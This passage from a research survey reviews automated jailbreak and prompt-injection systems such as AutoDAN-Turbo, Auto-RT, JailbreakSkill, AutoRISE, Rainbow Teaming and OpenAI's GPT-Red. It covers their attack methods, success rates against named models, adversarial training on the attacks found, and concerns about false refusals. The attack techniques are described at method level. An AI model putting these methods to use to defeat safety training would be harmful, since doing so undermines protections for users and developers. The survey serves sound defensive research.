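AutoDAN-Turbo writes only one prompt each time it retrieves strategies. *AutoDAN-Reasoning* (Liu and Xiao, 2025) keeps the released library but tries more prompts per turn. In its "best-of-N" version, the attacker writes N prompts with the retrieved strategies, sends them all to the target and continues from the one with the highest score. Its beam search version instead looks for good combinations of strategies. It starts with the W strategies that rank highest in retrieval and tries each one alone. It then combines each with every other strategy in a larger pool, one at a time, keeps the W highest-scoring combinations, and repeats the process up to a maximum combination size.

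With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as attacker, the unmodified method had an ASR of 68.9% on Llama 3.1 70B and 21.2% on OpenAI's o4-mini. Best-of-8 raised these figures to 82.0% and 26.1%, and beam search with a width of 8 raised them to 84.5% and 33.7%. Liu and Xiao conclude that combining strategies matters most against well-defended models. This may be true, but beam search can also send many more prompts. Best-of-8 sends eight per turn, while beam search with a pool of ten strategies and combinations of up to three could send 144 (8 + 72 + 64). A fair test would give both methods the same number of queries.

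### Training a model to write strategies

*Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; later version presented at ICLR 2026) replaces the written library with reinforcement learning. One model writes a general strategy without seeing any request, and a second applies it to a particular request. Training changes only the first model. A well-protected target refuses nearly everything, so the first model gets almost no reward to learn from.

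Auto-RT deals with this in two ways. If a strategy repeats earlier ones or the rewritten prompt has drifted from the request, it rejects the strategy before evaluating the target's response. It also tests each prompt on a copy of the target with weakened safety training. A prompt scores 0 if even the weakened copy responds safely, 1 if only the copy gives a harmful response, and 2 if the real target does too. The writer can therefore improve before any of its prompts work on the real target. Making the copy normally requires the target's weights, though placing harmful examples in the prompt can substitute.

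Auto-RT's evaluation comes closer to counting distinct attack mechanisms than a list of strategy names does. After the first attack, the team defended each target against the strategies found and then attacked again. Across 16 open models, Auto-RT's average ASR was 38.4% in the first round and 38.2% in the second. The ASR of AutoDAN, an older genetic algorithm that starts from human-written jailbreaks, fell from 55.2% to 17.9%. The team did not run AutoDAN-Turbo. Auto-RT also learns on one half of a HarmBench subset and is tested on the other, which avoids the overlap between training and test data in AutoDAN-Turbo. However, its ASR is averaged over the 100 strategies that did best on the test half, which inflates the result. Even so, its ASR on Llama 3 8B was only 15.0%.

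### Libraries on newer models

Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakSkill*, start from 16 strategies that people took from the literature and wrote up as separate instruction files, called skills. A planner chooses among them by their record in the request's risk category. For skill j and risk r, its score is

mean past score + 0.45 × √(log N / n)

where n is the number of times the system has tried skill j on risk r, and N is the total number of tries for that risk. The second term favours skills with few tries, and failures lower the first, which corrects the weakness in AutoDAN-Turbo's stored gains. On HarmBench, this rule averaged 68.1% within ten queries, compared with 60.7% for choosing skills at random.

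The 16 skills also overlap less than their descriptions might suggest. When Wen and colleagues tried each skill once on every HarmBench request, an average of 10.8 skills per target solved at least one request that no other skill did. In a second stage, a model studies the remaining unsolved requests and revises, combines or invents skills. A new skill stays if it solves at least one of those requests.

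The team reran AutoDAN-Turbo on the same models, which include several released in 2026. The table gives HarmBench ASR (%) with limits of 10 and 30 queries per request. For JailbreakSkill, the 30-query limit includes the second stage.

| Target | AutoDAN-Turbo, 10 | AutoDAN-Turbo, 30 | JailbreakSkill, 10 | JailbreakSkill, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 28.8 | 54.5 | 89.3 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 26.8 | 41.0 |
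| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.3 | 51.8 | 38.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 54.8 | 56.8 | 71.3 |
| GLM 5.2 | 11.3 | 30.3 | 61.0 | 80.0 |

AutoDAN-Turbo does worse here than PAIR and TAP, which it had beaten in 2024. Over eight targets with ten queries each, it averaged 29.6%, compared with 39.7% for PAIR and 54.6% for TAP. The main text does not specify whether it began with a trained library. If it had to learn within ten queries, low scores would be expected, because ten queries per request gave between 6% and 20% in Liu and colleagues' own learning stage. AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 77.2% in Dang and colleagues' comparison with RainbowPlus, but mostly against older models.

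The second stage's largest gain was on AdvBench, where JailbreakSkill's ASR against GPT-5.4 rose from 13.9% to 62.5%. Part of this gain came from making more attempts, since PAIR rose from 29.4% to 45.2% with the same 20 extra queries. But some of the new skills also worked on models not used to develop them. With one query per request, seven of these skills had an average ASR of 36.2% on the models they came from, 40.6% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 25.6% on GLM 5.2.

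### Rewriting the whole attack program

In all these systems, people write the code that turns a strategy into a prompt. AutoRISE lets a coding agent change that code too. The agent edits a Python program, runs it for five minutes and receives a score. ASR makes up 60% of the score, and the rest rewards variety and coverage. The agent keeps the edit if the score rises and otherwise restores the previous version.

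Gautam and colleagues tested how much this freedom matters by running three versions of the agent against GPT-4.1 for 30 cycles each. The first could change only numerical settings, the second could also add strategies written as text templates, and the third could change anything in the program. The second version imitates a strategy library such as AutoDAN-Turbo's, but it doesn't retrieve strategies based on the target model's response.

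| What the agent could change | Average ASR, cycles 18–30 | Peak ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Settings and strategy library | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Whole program | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The library agent added seven strategies, but after one or two cycles with each, the prompts began to resemble earlier ones. The unrestricted agent wrote functions that combined existing techniques, and rules that chose among them by type of harm. Gautam and colleagues attribute its lead to this freedom. The averages support them, but the library agent's best cycle was almost as good, which suggests a smaller advantage. The averages also include edits that the agents tried and then discarded, so they partly measure how often an experiment went wrong. The ablation used one run per version and one target. It shows that the unrestricted search was steadier, but not whether it can find much stronger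 attacks.

Gautam and colleagues also tested ready-made prompts from a later version of AutoDAN-Turbo on newer models, without adapting them. The prompts worked 35% of the time on GPT-4.1, 11% on o4-mini and never on GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. Because the prompts were fixed, these results don't show how well AutoDAN-Turbo would do if it could use its library to respond to refusals. The success rate of AutoRISE's own prompts fell in a similar way when it had developed them against easier targets, with an ASR of 87% on GPT-4.1 and 3% on GPT-5.4. A second set, developed against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, reached 12.2% on GPT-5.4 and 8.5% on GPT-5.2, which the agent had not attacked during the search.

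## Training models on the attacks that are found

Prompts that expose a model's weaknesses can also serve as training data. In adversarial training, a developer pairs each successful attack with a safe response and trains the model to give that response. Samvelyan and colleagues tried this with Rainbow Teaming's archives.

### Fine-tuning on Rainbow Teaming's archives

Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search against Llama 2-chat 7B until they had 15 archives, containing 1,500 prompts in total. They used 12 archives for training and kept the other three, with 300 prompts, for testing. The larger Llama 2-chat 70B wrote a safe refusal to each training prompt, guided by a system prompt the team wrote for this purpose. The team then fine-tuned the 7B model on these pairs of prompts and refusals.

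| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on the 300 test prompts, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| ASR on the 300 test prompts, judged by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| PAIR's ASR on JailbreakBench, judged by Llama Guard | 14% | 0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| Safety score | 0.883 | 0.897 |
| Helpfulness score | 0.518 | 0.513 |

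After training, about one prompt in 300 succeeded as judged by GPT-4, and about two in 300 as judged by Llama Guard. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point. The last two rows are ratings by a reward model, a model trained to score responses, on two public datasets from Anthropic. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute the slight fall in helpfulness to training only on adversarial prompts, and expect that adding ordinary helpful examples would prevent it.

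Rainbow Teaming takes the PAIR result as evidence that the training also protects against other kinds of attack. This is weak evidence because PAIR hardly worked on this model before the training. The 14% figure for PAIR appears to come from dividing the 14 prompts, out of 2,000, that Llama Guard accepted in the earlier JailbreakBench test by the benchmark's 100 behaviours.

### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

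The most informative result came from running Rainbow Teaming afresh against the fine-tuned model. After 2,000 iterations, 39% of the prompts in the new archive worked, far below the original 92% but more than a hundred times the 0.3% success rate on the test prompts.

The 300 test prompts were a fixed test of whether the model had learned to resist attacks like those already found. The model had not seen these prompts in training, but they came from the same attacker, grid and untrained target as the training prompts. The second search was an adaptive test, because the attacker could respond to the model's new behaviour and look for attacks that still worked.

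A model can do well on the test archives and still be vulnerable to a new search. Suppose ten framings get past the target before it is trained on the attacks, and three of them draw the most harmful responses. Because each cell keeps only one prompt, those three may fill most of the cells in all 15 archives. A model that learns to refuse them will do almost perfectly on the test archives, even though the other seven framings still work. A new search will find some of those seven, because the three that used to displace them now fail.

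A real attacker can also adapt, so the 39% is the better guide to how safe the model had become. A stronger attacker or a longer search might have raised that figure. The search reached 51% when the model had no extra training but used the safety prompt that Meta later withdrew, so fine-tuning on 1,200 attacks did only 12 points better than the prompt.

*TurboFuzzLLM* (2025), which attacks models by mutating prompt templates, also tested this kind of training. It fine-tuned Google's Gemma 7B on 1,171 successful attacks, each paired with a safe response that Gemma had written. Afterward, the old templates worked much less often, and a new search had a much lower ASR and needed many more queries per jailbreak. Training on known attacks can therefore make new ones harder to find, as it did for Rainbow Teaming, without ruling them out.

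Samvelyan and colleagues expect that alternating between search and training would strengthen the model further. This is plausible, but they ran only one round. Later rounds might find fewer and fewer attacks, or each might uncover a new group of framings that earlier training missed.

### False refusals and the Llama 3 recipe

Every response in Rainbow Teaming's training data was a refusal, so the model's ASR could have fallen partly because it refused more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. The paper doesn't report how often the model refused harmless requests after training. Its helpfulness score barely changed, which is mildly reassuring, but a score on general conversations can fail to show new refusals of harmless questions about topics such as medicines or locks. Running the model on the harmless counterparts to JailbreakBench's 100 behaviours would have tested this directly.

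Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists Rainbow Teaming among several techniques for generating extra adversarial examples for safety training. Most of the safety data came from people. The report gives no separate result for Rainbow Teaming, so its contribution to Llama 3's safety is unknown.

The Llama 3 team did track false refusals, along with unsafe responses. In addition to adversarial prompts, they collected "borderline" prompts, which look similar but deserve a helpful answer. They found that their 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter ones to reach comparable safety, and were worse at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones. The Rainbow Teaming experiment used Llama 2-chat 7B, which is close in size to the smaller models, so its failure to measure false refusals is more of a concern.

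### No published training on AutoDAN-Turbo's attacks

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on AutoDAN-Turbo's attacks. Liu and colleagues present the system as a red-teaming tool, though a developer could pair the prompts in its library with refusals to make training data. Computing time may be one obstacle. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), which used the released code to generate test prompts, reports that even half the original number of learning passes took more than seven days on an A100 GPU.

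Other researchers have used AutoDAN-Turbo to test defences. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) applied it to a model trained to check its own draft answers for safety, and found that this training made the model substantially more robust. But the strategy library came from attacks on a standard Llama 3.1 8B model, with 20 attempts per request, while the original system allowed up to 150. A full-length search against the defended model would have been a harder test.

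Auto-RT succeeded in a second round of attacks against targets already defended against the first, which gives some reason to doubt that one round of training on a library is enough. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) describes AutoDAN-Turbo as an attack on a "static" model and proposes training an attacker and a defender against each other instead.

### Training attacker and defenders together

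OpenAI has used this approach on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that learns against a group of defender models while they learn to resist it. OpenAI then used the attacks it found to train GPT-5.6, the company's latest model at the time. GPT-Red stores what it learns in its weights instead of in a grid of categories or a strategy library.

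It also mainly concerns prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, someone tries to make the model follow instructions that conflict with those of its developer or user. Direct injections arrive in a chat message, while indirect ones are hidden in material the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email.

Wallace and colleagues argue that fixed collections of attacks encourage overfitting. Attacks from human red-teamers, prompted models and real incidents are limited in number, so a model can learn their patterns and still fail against an attacker that adapts. Rainbow Teaming's results of 0.3% and 39% illustrate this well.

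Each round of training begins with a task for a defender model, such as answering a question using a search tool. The program chooses where an attacker model may insert text and what action the text should make the defender take. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result. The program then checks that the final version follows the rules, such as changing only the permitted text, and gives the attacker no reward if it breaks them. A valid attack is inserted into the defender's task, and the defender continues from that point. The attacker earns a reward if the defender takes the chosen action, while the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

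Because the defender must also finish its task, it can't succeed by refusing everything. Rainbow Teaming's training data had no such safeguard.

When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Against many defenders with different weaknesses, it learned to probe each one. In one run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker tailored them to specific defenders. In smaller experiments, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust to held-out direct injections than those trained against a fixed attacker.

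For the full run, OpenAI started the attacker from GPT-5.5 and trained it with about as much compute as it uses for reinforcement learning on one of its main models. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company began generating attacks to train GPT-5.6 only after GPT-Red had finished training. GPT-Red was therefore no longer learning when it supplied the attacks, and GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders it had learned against. Training GPT-5.6 on these attacks is closer to Rainbow Teaming's procedure than the term "self-play" suggests, although the attacks came from a much stronger attacker.

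### How GPT-5.6 performed

Wallace and colleagues did more than Samvelyan and colleagues to make their tests differ from the training data. For indirect injections, they ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each domain and the whole domain of agentic coding, in which a model uses a range of tools to work on software. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks in these tests, and 89% in the best case. Grading errors and ambiguous cases kept some scores below 100%, but many attacks could still have succeeded in the tests with lower scores.

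Results were better in the adaptive test, in which GPT-Red wrote new attacks on each model from GPT-5.3 onwards and could test and revise them as it went. The scenarios were modelled on a 2025 public competition and differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red's ASR fell with each model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6, even without the safeguards that OpenAI adds around its deployed models. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the competition. A human check showed that the one apparent success was a grading error.

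The 4% isn't directly comparable to Rainbow Teaming's 39%, because the 4% is the average success rate of prompt injection attempts and the 39% is the share of jailbreak prompts in a finished archive. Both tests used the attacker that had produced the training data. Training a new attacker against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test, since attackers in the self-play experiments repeatedly found new approaches after the defenders had learned to resist the old ones.

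For direct injections, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's attacks. Results on individual classes of attack are less extreme. On one difficult class, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI also says that normal capabilities were unaffected and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests, but neither the announcement nor the paper gives a false-refusal rate.

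These results provide little evidence about jailbreaks. GPT-Red was trained on some jailbreaks, with rewards based on how close the defender's response came to a maximally harmful answer. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it had less training on them, and their robustness results for GPT-5.6 concern prompt injection. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes a separate automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 GPU hours. OpenAI also says that automated red teaming will continue while the model is in use.

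### Joint training on jailbreaks

In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply joint training to jailbreaks, using much smaller models. They train an attacker, a defender and a judge in turn, starting from 200 HarmBench requests and nine ways of disguising them. The attacker loses reward if a prompt resembles its earlier successes. The defender gets −1 for an unsafe response, 0 for a bare refusal and 1 for a response that is both safe and helpful.

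To test what keeps the attacks varied, the team removed the joint training, the similarity penalty, or both. Their diversity score is based on how similar the attacks are in wording and meaning, and a higher score means more variety. The last two columns give ASR in per cent against two models of similar size.

| Attacker's training | Diversity | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
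| Joint training and penalty | 0.588 | 85.4 | 6.6 |
| Joint training only | 0.514 | 90.9 | 6.0 |
| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1 | 2.8 |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2 | 0.2 |

Without joint training or the penalty, the attacker produced near-copies of a few templates, which almost always worked on the weaker model and almost never on the stronger one. (The paper's text gives the success rate on the stronger model as 2.8%, but its table gives 0.2%.) Joint training raised the variety score more than the penalty did, even though the penalty targets the same two kinds of similarity that the score measures. This agrees with OpenAI's experience that attackers need changing or varied opponents. But the score doesn't count distinct strategies, and even the best attacker succeeded only 6.6% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B.

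The defenders also improved. After ten rounds, the ASR on JailbreakBench for a 14-billion-parameter model fell from 31.5% to 4.6%, with little change in its reasoning scores. The judges that supplied the rewards were less reliable at smaller sizes. On a test set of unsafe responses, refusals and helpful answers, the final 4-billion-parameter judge labeled 56.2% correctly, compared with 98.2% for the largest. Tan and colleagues tested the finished defenders on public benchmarks but did not train a new attacker against them, so their safety results are more comparable to Rainbow Teaming's 0.3% than to the 39% it reported after a new attack.
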